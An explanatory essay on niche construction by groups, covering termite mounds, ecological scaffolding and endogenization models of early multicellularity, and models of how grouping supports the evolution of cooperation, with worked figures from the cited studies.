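# How groups build the environment that keeps them organised: niche construction in biofilms, insect colonies, human institutions and AI agent teams

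## What is niche construction, and when does a group do it?

Niche construction is the process by which organisms change their surroundings and so change the natural selection that acts on themselves or others. Beavers do it by damming streams, and earthworms by working the soil. Biologists developed the idea mainly for individual organisms and their descendants. It is less clear whether a whole group can do it. The members would have to build something together, and it would have to favour the way of living together that produced it. The question arises for bacterial biofilms, insect colonies, human communities and their rules, and, more recently, teams of AI agents that write their own working files.

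Fungus-growing termites of the genus *Macrotermes*, found in the Old World tropics, live in earth mounds that can grow 10 metres high. Wisselink, Aanen and van ’t Padje (2020), in *The Longevity of Colonies of Fungus-Growing Termites and the Stability of the Symbiosis*, describe how workers mix soil particles with clay and saliva into a hard outer wall, which keeps out predators and stops the colony from drying out. Tunnels and air ducts regulate temperature and moisture inside. Workers constantly repair the wall because rain keeps eroding it. In social insects, a queen can live more than 20 years while a worker lives a few months, according to *Disentangling the aging gene expression network of termite queens* (2021). Almost every worker in an established colony therefore hatches inside a mound that earlier workers built and helps maintain it for later ones.

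The mound also outlasts the colony. Nobody has reported a fungus-growing termite colony that replaced its dead king or queen, and Wisselink and colleagues estimate that a colony lives at most about 20 years. The largest mounds took longer than that to build, so they probably grew under a succession of colonies, sometimes of different species. *Radiocarbon dating of large termite mounds of the miombo woodland of Katanga, DR Congo* (Erens, Boudin and colleagues, 2015) reports dates for carbon from four mounds of *Macrotermes falciger*. Half a metre above ground level, the carbon was 2,119 to 2,335 years old in an abandoned mound 6.3 metres high, and 684 to 796 years old in an abandoned mound about half that height. The ages from the two inhabited mounds were out of sequence, perhaps because fresh carbon had leached down from the live nest, so the evidence for long use comes from only two mounds.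 At 20 years each, about a hundred colonies could have occupied the older mound in succession over 2,100 years, but nobody knows how many did or how long it stood empty between them.

Stellenbosch University's *Uncovering ancient wonders* (2024) gives a much larger figure, 34,000 years, for inhabited mounds of a different termite in Namaqualand, South Africa. Wisselink and colleagues note that researchers dispute whether termites made mounds of that type at all, so the Katanga dates are safer.

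### Selection, and the environments that organisms make

Explaining why a long-lived mound might matter for evolution requires the ordinary account of natural selection. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced it to three principles, which Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls perhaps the most commonly cited summary. Individuals in a population differ (variation), different types survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments (differences in fitness), and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). Suppose that termite colonies differ in the thickness of their walls, that thick-walled colonies lose fewer nests to predators and so send out more winged young, and that the colonies those young found also have thick walls. Thick walls will become more common,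 even if no individual colony changes. The principles don't refer to genes or to any particular kind of individual, and Lewontin held that they apply at every level of biological organisation, which makes it possible to ask about selection on groups.

Levins and Lewontin (1983), in *The Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution*, describe classical Darwinism as a theory in which two forces act on the organism. Mutation supplies variants regardless of what the organism needs, and the environment, which changes through geology and weather under its own laws, removes some of them. Laland and Sterelny (2006), in *Seven Reasons (Not) to Neglect Niche Construction*, quote the biologist George Williams stating the same view bluntly: "organisms adapt to their environment, never vice versa."

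Richard Lewontin, an evolutionary biologist at Harvard, thought this left out half of what happens. Organisms do not face a fixed set of problems, because they make some of the problems themselves, and remove others. Levins and Lewontin therefore call the organism a subject of its own evolution as well as an object of it. Biologists often write the contrast as two pairs of equations. Let O stand for the state of the organisms and E for the state of the environment. The older picture is

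dO/dt = f(O, E)  and  dE/dt = g(E).

Organisms change in a way that depends on what they are and where they live, and the environment changes on its own schedule. In Lewontin's picture the second equation becomes

dE/dt = g(O, E).

The only difference is one extra letter, but it means that nobody can work out the history of the environment first and then fit the organisms to it, because each history depends on the other.

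*An introduction to niche construction theory* (Laland, Matthews and Feldman, 2016) credits the Oxford biologist John Odling-Smee with naming the process in 1988 and arguing that it is an evolutionary process in its own right, a status still in dispute. The definition is deliberately broad. It covers organisms that alter a place and those that move to a different one, since both change the selection they face. It also covers by-products. Snails in the Negev desert eat lichens that grow inside rock and in doing so make soil that supports much of the local ecosystem, though nobody thinks they evolved to make soil. *Niche construction* (Odling-Smee, Laland and Feldman, 1996) lists nests, holes, burrows, paths, webs, dams and chemical environments among the things that organisms construct. Laland and Sterelny count some 9,500 known species of ants and 2,000 of termites, nearly all of which build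 some kind of nest, although some leading biologists in the mid-twentieth century still regarded control over the environment as more or less a human speciality.

Odling-Smee also introduced the term ecological inheritance, for altered surroundings that outlast their makers and that later generations encounter. A beaver family may keep up a dam for decades, longer than any one beaver lives, and the dam and its lake affect which beavers do well for as long as they remain. On this view, offspring inherit both a set of genes and a modified environment. Genes have to be copied and pass from parent to offspring, whereas a dam or a mound only has to persist, and anyone can move in, including members of another species. Many constructions, such as a spider's web, change their maker's prospects but don't last long enough to be an inheritance.

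In models of ecological inheritance, populations respond to selection with delays that ordinary selection models would not lead us to expect. Laland and Sterelny summarise work that follows two genes. The first affects how much the organisms add to some resource in the environment, and the second affects a trait whose value depends on the amount of that resource. Earthworms are a plausible example. Their burrowing changes the soil over many generations, which then affects what kind of skin and how much mucus suit an earthworm. Because the resource builds up slowly, the second gene responds late. If selection on the first gene stops or reverses, the resource keeps accumulating for some generations, and the second gene keeps changing in its old direction. A population at equilibrium is also slow to leave it. These models are specialised, with two genes and simple rules, but Laland and Sterelny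 report that other mathematical methods give consistent results.

### How to tell whether it has happened

Almost any activity alters the surroundings somehow, so the idea needs a standard of evidence. Blake Matthews and colleagues proposed one in 2014, and Laland and colleagues give it in simplified form:

1. An organism significantly modifies environmental conditions.
2. The modification influences the selection acting on some recipient, which may be the builder itself or another species.
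3. At least one recipient population evolves in response to the modification.

Niche construction requires only the first two criteria. The last tests whether evolution followed from it. Laland and colleagues accept that "significantly" leaves a lot to judgement. In practice, a researcher has to decide whether the change is large and lasting enough that it could plausibly affect selection. *Operational definition of niche construction*, on the field's own website, is a little stricter about the outcome and requires a "detectable" evolutionary response.

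Nests are often used to illustrate niche construction, but Laland and colleagues concede that for many nests and burrows, nobody has yet shown that the building affected the evolution of the builder or of any other species. A termite mound plainly meets the first criterion. It very probably meets the second too, since it protects the colony from things that would otherwise kill it, but separate evidence is needed to show an evolutionary response.

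Dairy farming is one case that does have such evidence. People who kept milk animals changed the diet available to their descendants. This created selection for the ability to digest milk sugar in adulthood, and the gene variants responsible spread. Laland and colleagues call this the best-researched example of human culture changing selection on human genes.

### When the builder is a group

The dairy case also shows why these criteria are too loose for a claim about groups. Even if whole villages kept their herds in common and passed them down, the trait that evolved was the ability of individual adults to digest milk. That doesn't show whether keeping cows made the villages more cooperative or helped them hold together.

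A claim that a collective constructs its niche must meet three further conditions, where a collective is a group whose members interact enough to have effects as a whole. The members must make the structure jointly, later members or later groups must encounter it, and it must favour the collective organisation that made it, meaning the pattern of grouping, cooperation and division of work among the members. These conditions are a working test devised for comparing very different kinds of group, not a published standard.

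A hundred birds that each build a nest in the same tree fail on joint making. A camp that its occupants take down every morning fails on persistence. The condition about favouring the organisation is the hardest to meet, because a structure can be useful without meeting it. Write W(organised) for the long-run reproductive success of individuals that live in the organised way, and W(other) for that of individuals that do not. The structure favours the organisation only if the difference

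W(organised) − W(other)

is greater with the structure than without it. A mound that sheltered solitary insects just as well as it sheltered a colony would raise both terms equally. It would be good for everybody and would do nothing for colony life.

The *Macrotermes* mound meets the easier conditions. Thousands of workers build it, and both later workers and later colonies encounter it. Within one colony, the benefit goes to the builders' relatives, because the later workers are offspring of the same king and queen. Between colonies, it may not, because the winged young fly off to found nests elsewhere, and whoever settles in the abandoned mound may be unrelated to the builders or belong to another species. Wisselink and colleagues suggest two reasons why old mounds are reoccupied. New colonies may choose them as good sites, or they may settle at random and survive better where a mound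 already stands. If the second explanation is right, old mounds improve a new colony's chances, but they favour the builders' organisation only to the extent that the newcomers live in a similar way.

Selection could favour grouped life in two ways. Individuals inclined to live in groups may leave more offspring than loners, or the groups themselves may vary, reproduce and pass on their traits, so that selection acts on groups much as it acts on organisms. The second way requires groups to have what *Individuality Through Ecology* (Bourrat, Takacs and colleagues, 2024) calls Darwinian properties. Groups must be discrete, so that one can tell where one group ends and another begins, or they could not vary. They must reproduce, so that some can leave more new groups than others. They must also have heredity, so that a new group resembles the one it came from more than it resembles the rest.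 A termite colony has all three properties, since it has a boundary and sends out winged young that found colonies of the same kind. Many groups lack at least one, but an outside structure such as separate patches of food (an ecological scaffold) can give them these properties, and a group may later evolve its own replacement for the scaffold (endogenization).

The claim that a structure sustains a group is ambiguous. It can mean that the group depends on the structure now and would fall apart without it. It can also mean that the structure selects for grouped life over generations, so that there are later more such groups, or more individuals disposed to form them, than there would otherwise have been. Breaking open a mound and watching the colony suffer shows that the colony depends on the mound now, but showing that mounds made colony life more common requires following descendants or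 comparing populations with and without the structure.

A bacterial mat can meet only the everyday sense. Bourrat and colleagues describe bacteria that live on reeds in a pond and form mats by producing a sticky polymer. If the cells make too little of it, the mat collapses, so the polymer keeps the mat going from hour to hour. But if there is only one mat, on one reed, and it breaks up without founding another, there is no population of mats for selection to act on, and no later mat inherits anything from it. If the cells that came out of it are also no better represented in the pond than cells that never joined a mat, the polymer held a group together but did not make grouped life more common.

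Selection inside such a mat may even work against the polymer. The polymer is a public good, meaning that it takes resources to produce and benefits others besides its producer. A cell that makes none is a free rider: it still floats with the rest, and it can use the resources it saves to divide. Say that ten cells each give up 1 unit of growth to make polymer that adds 3 units in total, shared equally among all ten. Each cell gains 3 − 1 = 2. If one cell stops producing, the benefit per cell falls to 2.7. The free rider gains the full 2.7, while each of the nine producers gains only 1.7. The free rider now does better than its neighbours, and better than it did as a producer. If its descendants inherit the trait, they will become more common until there is too little polymer to hold the mat up, and then every cell loses, including the free riders. Bourrat and colleagues treat this as a tragedy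 of the commons. They give cancer as an example inside the body, where cells that put their resources into their own multiplication can kill the organism they live in.

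## How can an environment that a group builds replace support from outside?

Free riders in a bacterial mat would do less harm if mats competed, because only mats of producers would last long enough to start new ones. But this works only if mats already start new mats that resemble them, and the first clumps of cells presumably did not. Bourrat and colleagues point out that explaining how groups first came to reproduce by selection among groups is circular, because such selection requires groups that already reproduce.

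Some groups may have avoided the problem through a change inside their cells. In snowflake yeast, cells fail to separate fully when they divide, so they form clusters, which multiply by breaking apart. Bourrat and colleagues accept this explanation where it applies, but doubt that it covers every origin of multicellular life, which arose in at least 25 different groups of organisms. In their alternative, the surroundings can act as an ecological scaffold, making groups reproduce before they have any means of doing so themselves. This leaves open how a group could ever manage without its scaffold, and whether something the group builds could replace it.

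### Patches of food that make groups reproduce

In 2020 Andrew Black, Pierrick Bourrat and Paul Rainey published a mathematical model of a very simple scaffold. It consists of separate patches of food and something, such as wind or a tide, that carries cells between patches at a regular interval, T. One round goes like this:

1. A single cell lands on each patch, which holds a fixed amount of food.
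2. The cell and its descendants divide, using up food as they do so. None of them can move to another patch.
3. As food runs short, deaths overtake births and the population shrinks.
4. At time T, the model draws founders at random from all the cells still alive, one for each fresh patch. A patch with more living cells therefore tends to found more new patches.

Let x be the number of cells on a patch, y the food left and N the food at the start. Cells die at a rate of 1, and they divide at a rate β multiplied by the fraction of food remaining:

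dx/dt = βx(y/N) − x  and  dy/dt = −βx(y/N).

The population peaks when births equal deaths, which happens when y/N = 1/β. For β = 1.8, this is when 56% of the food is left. With a million units of food, the peak comes at about time 16.5. Cells with a higher β reach a larger peak, but sooner, and they die back faster.

Which patches send out the most cells then depends on when dispersal happens. If T is 10, the populations are still growing, and a patch of fast-growing cells has the most cells to send out. If T is 30, the fast growers have already used up much of their food and died back, and a patch of slower cells has more survivors. Black, Bourrat and Rainey let mutation change β in small steps, up to 2, and ran the model 50 times for 200 rounds. With T at 10, growth rates rose to the maximum. With T at 30, they fell, and the number of cells alive at dispersal rose. Growth settled at roughly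 the rate that made the population peak at dispersal.

Fast-growing mutants still beat slow cells whenever the two share a patch. They lose in the long run because a patch that they dominate has few survivors to send out. It matters a great deal that a single cell founds each patch. A fast mutant has only the rest of the interval in which it arises to displace its neighbours, and every new patch then starts again with one type. If several cells founded each patch, fast and slow types would compete from the beginning, and new patches would resemble their parent patches less.

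The surroundings supply all three Darwinian properties in this model. Gaps between patches make the groups discrete, dispersal makes them reproduce, and single founders give them heredity. The cells only have to grow and mutate. Even so, they can evolve traits that would be of little use to a cell living alone. In a second version of the model, some divisions produced a sterile cell that ate food but could never found a patch. Selection eliminated sterile cells when they did nothing useful, but when they helped other cells to disperse and T was 30, the share of divisions that produced one rose to about 15%.

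Natural examples of scaffolds are hard to identify. Bourrat and colleagues suggest tidal pools, reeds standing in a pond, and the bodies of hosts that microbes infect one after another. They also admit that a scaffold disappears once groups no longer need it, so it is hard to check whether any particular past transition began with one.

Better evidence comes from a laboratory experiment in *Evolutionary dynamics of nascent multicellular lineages* (Doulcier, Remigi and colleagues, 2025), which used glass vials in place of reeds. The bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* overproduces cellulose to form mats at the surface of still broth, where it can get oxygen. Each mat had to hold together for six days and produce some cells that made no cellulose. The experimenters moved those cells to a fresh vial, where their descendants had three days to start making mats again. When a lineage failed at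 any stage, the experimenters replaced it with a copy of a surviving one.

In an earlier experiment that ran for ten such cycles, one lineage eventually took over because a mutation made its cellulose production switch on and off at a high rate. In the 2025 study, lineages with this switch went extinct less often over ten further cycles than otherwise identical lineages in which the researchers had disabled it. In wider vials, where mats collapsed more easily, a new switch evolved among lineages that had started without one. Selection among vials can therefore improve a trait that matters to the group. But the experimenters supplied the vials and single founders and carried out the transfers throughout, and never tested whether the mats could reproduce without this help.

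### Taking the scaffold away

In the patch model, groups could not last without support from outside. Bourrat (2022) explains in *Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality by Endogenization of Scaffolded Properties* that if cells could move between patches at any time, a mutant that grew faster would no longer exhaust its own patch and die there. It would leave more descendants, which would invade the patches of slower cells. Fast growers would soon take over, perhaps until they had stripped every patch, and any way of dividing the cells into groups would become arbitrary. Bourrat calls the properties of groups in this model "Darwinian-like" because they come entirely from the surroundings.

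Bourrat built a simulation to find out whether endogenization could free groups from their scaffold. It has 200 patches on a 20-by-10 grid, and each patch starts with one cell. A single gene determines both a cell's growth rate, which lies between 0 and 2, and its stickiness. Each mutation changes the growth rate by 1% of the maximum. Slow-growing cells are stickier than fast-growing ones, so they are more likely to stay on their patch and better at keeping outsiders from settling there. A real cell might combine slow growth with stickiness by putting resources into making glue instead of growing.

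All the cells on a patch die if their number exceeds a maximum, S, or if the patch becomes 30 cell generations old. Every T generations, ordinary division and movement stop for one generation, and a single cell from each patch gets a chance to found a group elsewhere if its growth rate is below 0.5. Sticky cells can therefore reproduce as a group at intervals, while fast cells spread individually in between.

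Bourrat tested all 72 combinations of eight values of T (from 3 to 10) and nine values of S (from 4 to 20). Each combination ran for 30,000 cell generations under three regimes.

| Regime | When cells can change patch | Growth rate at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No scaffold | Whenever they divide | Close to the maximum of 2 in every condition |
| Scaffold | Only every T generations | Below 0.3 in most conditions |
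| Scaffold lifted after 1,500 generations | Every T generations at first, then whenever they divide | Below 0.5 or rising towards 2, depending on T and S |

Some populations under the scaffold died out when T was above eight and S was below ten, because the cells exhausted their patch before they could send out a founder.

In the third regime, when T was short and groups were small, growth stayed below 0.5 for the remaining 28,500 generations, even though cells were now free to move. The population could return to fast-growing, free-living cells when T was long or groups could grow large. With a maximum of 12 cells per patch, populations with T at 10 had reverted by the end of the run. Those with T at 9 had begun to revert but needed more than 30,000 generations to finish.

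Slow growth can persist after the barriers have gone, even though fully fast, free-living cells would do better. A lineage can reach that state only through many small steps, and the early ones do more harm than good. A cell that mutates to grow slightly faster gains in the short run, but its patch runs out of food sooner, and if its growth rate passes 0.5 it can no longer found a new group. This penalty is weaker when T is long, because new groups are rarely founded, and when S is large, because overuse is less likely.

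Bourrat calls the results preliminary, and they depend heavily on two assumptions. The first is that mutations are small. If a single mutation could turn a slow cell into a fast one, its descendants would destroy the groups, unless the groups had also evolved a way to suppress such mutants. The second is that stickiness and slow growth are linked. A cell in this model cannot get better at leaving its patch without also growing faster and wearing the patch out, and Bourrat attributes the groups' survival to this link. The link seems reasonable if making the glue uses resources that a cell could otherwise use to grow. It is much less obvious that the same glue would also keep strangers out, and Bourrat acknowledges that the *Pseudomonas* mats are not known to do this.

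Lifting the scaffold also leaves much of it in place. Food still comes in patches, and the surroundings still give sticky groups a chance to reproduce every T generations. The groups no longer need the ban on moving between patches in the meantime, which is a real but partial change.

### A valley between two ways of living

*Stability of ecologically scaffolded traits during evolutionary transitions in individuality* (Doulcier, Takacs and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general account of when a trait will outlast the scaffold that favoured it. It uses a fitness landscape, in which height shows how well individuals with a given trait reproduce. If mutations are small, selection moves a population uphill. Suppose the landscape has one peak for living independently and another for living in a coordinated group, with a valley between them. A population on the first peak cannot reach the second,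 because every route starts downhill.

A scaffold can remove the peak for independent living from the landscape, so the population climbs the only peak left. If the scaffold later goes and the old peak returns, the population stays where it is because it has already crossed the valley. This requires that both ways of living be stable in ordinary surroundings, that independent living be unstable under the scaffold, and that the scaffold last long enough for the population to get across.

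In the underlying model, each patch holds R units of food. Particles, which might be cells or molecules, eat one unit at a time. After each unit, a particle either copies itself, with probability p, or leaves for an empty patch. In the first version, p is a fixed trait, and each patch size has a single best value of p. When patches shrink, p evolves to suit small patches, and when they grow again, it evolves back. Scaffolding works in this version, but its effect doesn't last because there is no fitness valley to stop p from evolving back.

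In the second version, particles respond to company. A trait θ sets the probability of copying:

p = θ if the particle is alone, and p = 1 − θ if it is not.

At θ = 0.5, a particle's behaviour doesn't depend on whether other particles are present. At θ = 1, a lone particle always copies itself, and a particle that shares its patch always leaves. A patch then uses one unit of food to make a second particle and another to send one away, so it sends out R/2 particles over its lifetime, which is the most any patch can send.

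When R is 100, this landscape has two stable points, at θ ≈ 0.41 and θ = 1, with the bottom of the valley between them near 0.66. A population that starts at 0.5 moves to 0.41 and stays there. When R is 20, the valley disappears and only full coordination is stable. Doulcier and colleagues therefore ran simulations in which R went from 100 to 20 and back to 100. If the small patches (R = 20) lasted long enough, the population reached θ = 1 and stayed there after the large patches returned. If they lasted too briefly, it fell back to 0.41. At intermediate durations, the result depended on when the right mutations happened to appear. Engineers and physicists call such dependence on past conditions hysteresis.

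The scaffold can also vary across space instead of over time. In another simulation, Doulcier and colleagues arranged 980 patches along a gradient from rich to poor and put the first particles at the rich end. Coordination evolved only in patches with fewer than about 39 units of food, but it then spread back into the rich patches and displaced the original type. They call the places where this can begin "Goldilocks zones". If they are right, these zones could matter a lot even if they are rare. Hydrothermal vents, for example, cover a tiny part of the ocean floor, and some researchers think that the first cells formed there.

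The groups in this model are very small, though. With perfect coordination, a patch holds one or two particles at any moment. Doulcier and colleagues relaxed their assumptions enough to get groups with an average maximum size of around four, but the hysteresis tends to vanish as groups grow. The patches also never disappear, because removing the scaffold only means making them larger again. The simulations therefore show that coordination can survive a change in patch size, but not that a group of thousands of cells could survive losing its patches altogether.

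### Walls that the cells make themselves

In all of these models, the outside world must first provide the scaffold. *Biological arrow of time* (2024) reports that Watson and colleagues, who favour a different account of these transitions, object to the need for "fortuitous extrinsic conditions". Goldilocks zones are one possible reply, since the lucky conditions would have to occur in only a few places. Bourrat and colleagues also suggest a second reply, that cells might make the scaffold themselves.

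Bourrat first sketched the idea in 2022. Dead cells or waste could build up into a barrier around a patch, limiting growth inside and keeping other cells out. At first this would harm the cells inside, because they would die when their food ran out. But it would also put them in much the same position as the cells in the patch model. Selection would then favour restraint in using food, as well as any mutation that helped a few cells to get out and settle elsewhere. In the 2024 version, waste collects at the edge of the food as cells feed, and the cells lose the ability to move away, as happens in biofilms. The edges become sharper over time. Groups might then evolve the ability to use a second kind of food that cells cannot exploit alone, which would give the cells a lasting advantage in staying together.

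This would be niche construction by a group in the full sense, because many cells would contribute to the wall, later cells would be born inside it, and it would favour cells that lived with restraint and in groups. The wall would also be easy to inherit. Any founder that feeds will produce waste, so a new group would rebuild the wall without carrying any of it along.

Waste is also a good starting material because a cell gains little by withholding it. A cell that makes less glue saves resources, but it produces waste whenever it feeds. Free riding would become a problem only later, if cells began to put resources into the wall because it had become useful. Whether members would keep contributing to a shared structure is a separate question.

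The idea is weakest in explaining how groups reproduce. A wall separates groups, but it doesn't help founders leave, and it probably makes leaving harder. In the 2020 model, wind or tide regularly carried founders out. If cells build the wall but still need the tide to carry them across it, they have replaced only one of the scaffold's two functions. Bourrat relies on new mutations to replace the other, and these would have to arise before the trapped cells ate all their food. That could easily fail in most patches, so the idea needs either a great many patches or a wall that leaks a little in its early stages.

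A formal model would settle some of this, and Bourrat and colleagues said they would produce one. As of late 2026, a few models cover parts of the path from waste to wall to reproducing group, but no published model seems to cover all of it.

The most recent study, *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* (Papale, Kulish and colleagues, 2026), is about chemistry before life. It simulates two types of unit, A and B, that cannot reproduce. The local environment produces them, as the pores of a hydrothermal vent might produce molecules. Each new unit can alter its site to make more units of the same type likely. At regular intervals an extinction removes every unit, but the alterations remain. In one simulation, B began with twice A's production rate, and only A altered its surroundings. With unlimited resources, A made up 83% of the population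 after two extinctions.

Papale and colleagues then set up a grid of 10 by 10 sites, only one of which produced A at the start. At each extinction, a unit had a 1% chance of drifting to a neighbouring site instead of disappearing. B units lasted twice as long as A units but did not alter their sites. A was more common than B across the grid after 20 extinctions and had almost replaced B after 35.

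Construction did not always prevail in these simulations. In a single site where both types altered their surroundings, and A did so twice as effectively, B's longer life kept their numbers similar. Still, the model makes an important part of the constructive path more credible. No unit passes anything directly to another, so the altered sites alone fill the role that heredity normally does. The units never have to make a boundary, however, because the hundred sites exist from the beginning.

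Groups can also form without any patches. *Multiscale selection in spatially structured populations* describes a model in which individuals live on a continuous surface, compete with those nearby, and can help their neighbours at a cost to their own reproduction. They gather into colonies without being put into compartments, and the colonies make it easier for helping to evolve. This partly answers the objection about lucky conditions. But the colonies are only clusters of individuals, and they build nothing that could outlast them and affect later colonies.

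An earlier version of *The key role of cheaters in the persistence of cooperation* simulates a biofilm whose cells produce the matrix that holds them together. The matrix increases the attraction between cells a hundredfold, and cells that make it divide at a fifth of the normal rate. The simulation was designed to study how cells that make no matrix affect the survival of those that do, but it would also be a natural starting point for a model of groups that build their own boundaries.

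Putting these pieces together looks feasible, but until somebody does it, the constructive path remains plausible but undemonstrated. Bourrat also mentions a simpler way construction might help once a group has formed. Its members could change their surroundings so that single cells did badly there, or so that patches of slow growers had an advantage. This would help with the main weakness of the 2022 simulation, where one large mutation towards fast growth could destroy the groups. Such a mutant would gain much less from growing fast if free-living cells could not thrive in the altered surroundings. Bourrat's simulation does not include this possibility either.

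### Inside or outside the group

Biologists and philosophers disagree about whether depending on a wall made by its own cells would make a group an individual, meaning a unit that takes part in natural selection in its own right.

The philosopher Ellen Clarke holds that a group becomes an individual through mechanisms that keep it distinct from other groups and mechanisms that control conflict within it. In a 2013 footnote that Bourrat quotes, Clarke allows that it may be enough, "especially in the early stages of a transition", for these mechanisms to exist in the environment, so long as they are stable enough for their effects to be heritable. On this view, the groups in the patch model could already count as individuals, because the gaps between patches keep them distinct and founding by single cells limits conflict.

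Bourrat disagrees and requires the mechanisms to be internal, for two reasons. First, allowing external mechanisms would count some groups as individuals that few biologists would call individuals. If deer formed herds only because grass grows in patches, and faster herds escaped predators more often and left more young, the herds would vary, reproduce and pass on their speed, but a herd's speed would just be the speed of the deer in it. Second, if only the surroundings hold a group together, a small change in them can dissolve it, and Bourrat thinks that an individual must be able to withstand some change.

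The deer example is less damaging to Clarke than it looks. Bourrat accepts that the patch model avoids the problem, because cells on a patch affect one another by eating the same food, whereas the deer in the example do not interact. One can also reject the herd on Clarke's own terms, since nothing in it controls conflict. That leaves fragility as the main reason, and Bourrat concedes that fragility is a matter of degree. Even animal bodies can partly break down into competing cells, as they do in cancer, so resistance to every possible disturbance would be too strict a test.

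Clarke's and Bourrat's positions differ little for structures that a group builds. Bourrat doubts that anything outside a group could stay stable for long unless something inside the group controlled it, and adds that such control would make the mechanism at least partly internal. A reed in a pond is external on either view, because the bacteria don't affect whether it stands. A wall that cells rebuild whenever it breaks is outside every cell, but whether it lasts depends on what the cells do. Clarke could call the wall an environmental mechanism and Bourrat could call it a partly internal one, but they would expect much the same behaviour from the group.

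The boundary between inside and outside also moves as groups evolve. The matrix that a single bacterium secretes is part of its surroundings, but biologists treat the matrix that animal cells secrete and live in as part of the animal. Bourrat and colleagues argue that a theory of how multicellular life began must account for this shift. Shells may have a similar history. According to one disputed hypothesis, they began as a by-product of cells getting rid of excess calcium and only later gave protection. Some relatives of the squid now carry their shells inside the body. Griesemer and Shavit (2023), in *Scaffolding individuality*, write more generally that reproducing systems tend to "hybridize with environmental components".

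It may be more useful to ask who benefits from a structure than whether it is part of the body. *Exbodiment* (2024) summarises a mathematical theory from 2009 that takes this approach. The cells of a body's tissues die with it, so for the reproductive cells they are material, just as a nest is. But tissue sits right beside the reproductive cells and nearly everything it gathers goes to them, whereas competitors can take over a nest or a hive. According to the theory, organisms can evolve to put useful work into outside structures only if they can keep most of the benefit.

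An old termite mound does poorly by this standard because a colony of another species can move in when the builders die. A wall of waste would do well while it kept strangers out, but once its builders had starved or left, any cell that got in would have a ready-made shelter.

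## Why would members pay for structures that everyone shares?

Unlike a wall of waste, most shared structures take labour or resources to build. Termites work to build a mound and bacteria use sugar and protein to make a matrix, yet free riders get the shelter too.

The usual explanation for why individuals help others at a disadvantage to themselves is that cooperators tend to end up together, so most of the benefit goes to other cooperators. This can happen when individuals live in small groups or among relatives, but the explanation takes those living arrangements for granted. In *The Concurrent Evolution of Cooperation and the Population Structures that Support it*, Powers, Penn and Watson (2011) asked how such arrangements evolve, and argued that the benefits of cooperation can select for the kind of grouping that supports it. They call this social niche construction, meaning the evolution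 of traits that change who interacts with whom, and so change selection on cooperation.

### How grouping changes the game

Ryan, Powers and Watson (2015), in *Social niche construction and evolutionary transitions in individuality*, explain the idea with two-player games. Suppose each player gets a payoff of R = 1 when both cooperate and P = 0 when neither does. When only one cooperates, the cooperator gets S = −0.5 and the free rider gets T = 1.5. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A player gets more by free riding whether the other cooperates (1.5 rather than 1) or free rides (0 rather than −0.5), yet two free riders do worse than two cooperators.

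Now suppose that individuals meet their own type with probability a, and otherwise meet somebody at random. On average, the game then works as if S and T had changed to

S′ = S + a(R − S)  and  T′ = T + a(P − T).

With the numbers above, S′ = −0.5 + 1.5a and T′ = 1.5 − 1.5a. Once a exceeds one third, S′ is above 0 and T′ is below 1, so cooperating gives a higher payoff than defecting whatever the rest of the population does. This happens because individuals meet different partners, not because they have become more generous.

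Many heritable traits can raise a. Cells may stick together after dividing, offspring may settle close to home, and animals may recognise their kin. Ryan and colleagues also include traits that change the payoffs directly, such as punishment. They describe a feedback loop that can start from a rare mutation:

1. The mutation makes its bearers interact more with one another.
2. Cooperation pays better among the bearers than elsewhere, so it becomes more common among them.
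3. Cooperation raises the bearers' average reproduction, and the grouping mutation spreads with it.

The grouping trait spreads because its bearers are also likely to carry the gene for cooperation, an association that geneticists call linkage disequilibrium. Selection need not favour the grouping trait for its own sake.

The loop needs only selection on individuals, so it also avoids the circular explanation in which selection among groups produces the first groups. As cooperation spreads, the members of a group have more equal prospects and the group changes less during its lifetime. More of the remaining differences are then between groups, and a new kind of selection can act on them.

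Ryan and colleagues tentatively suggest sea anemones as a possible case. *Anthopleura sola* lives alone and its young disperse, so neighbours are seldom close relatives and compete for space on the rock. The related species *Anthopleura elegantissima* also reproduces by dividing, and the copies stay side by side, share resources and fight other colonies. This fits the theory, but it doesn't show that the benefits of cooperation made the copies stay together.

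### A model with two genes

The 2011 model follows 1,000 individuals, each with two genes. One gene determines whether an individual contributes to a public good, and the other sets the founding group size it prefers, from 1 to 40 individuals. Individuals with similar size preferences form groups together, whether or not they cooperate. The groups grow for five generations, then everyone disperses into one pool and new groups form. Between rounds, 1% of individuals mutate. Nine in ten of these mutations change the preferred size by one, and the rest turn a cooperator into a free rider or the reverse.

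Powers and colleagues ran two versions of a game in which cooperating benefits both partners. In both versions, cooperating costs 1, or half that if the partner also cooperates. The benefit is 0.9 in the first version, which is a prisoner's dilemma, and 1.1 in the second, which is a snowdrift game.

| Who meets whom | Payoff with benefit 0.9 | Payoff with benefit 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator meets cooperator | 0.4 | 0.6 |
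| Cooperator meets free rider | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Free rider meets cooperator | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Free rider meets free rider | 0 | 0 |

When almost everybody is a free rider (second row), a rare cooperator loses slightly in the prisoner's dilemma but gains slightly in the snowdrift game. Selection within groups therefore eliminates cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma but keeps some of them in the snowdrift game.

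Both versions began with a preferred group size of 20. At that size, cooperation settles at 0% in the prisoner's dilemma, apart from new mutants, and at 16.67% in the snowdrift game. The snowdrift payoffs alone would also produce 16.67% in one large, well-mixed group, so groups of 20 gave cooperators almost no help.

After 6,000 rounds, the average preferred group size in both versions had fallen close to 1 and nearly everybody cooperated. To test whether the association between the genes was responsible, Powers and colleagues still formed groups by size preference but drew the members' behaviour from the whole population, so small groups no longer kept the cooperators they had produced. Under the prisoner's dilemma, preferred size then did not change significantly and cooperation did not increase.

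This result fills a gap in the patch model of Black, Bourrat and Rainey, where the surroundings ensured that a single cell founded each group. Here, founding by one individual evolves, but the modellers still impose regular dispersal.

### Why small groups help cooperators

Small groups differ more from one another than large ones do, simply by chance. If a proportion P of the population cooperates and n individuals found each group at random, the variance between groups in the share of cooperators is

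P(1 − P)/n.

When half the population cooperates, this variance is 0.25/n, which is 0.0625 for groups of 4 and 0.00625, a tenth as much, for groups of 40. Among groups of 4, one in 16 is all cooperators and one in 16 is all free riders. Among groups of 40, about 96% have between 14 and 26 cooperators, and about one in a trillion has none.

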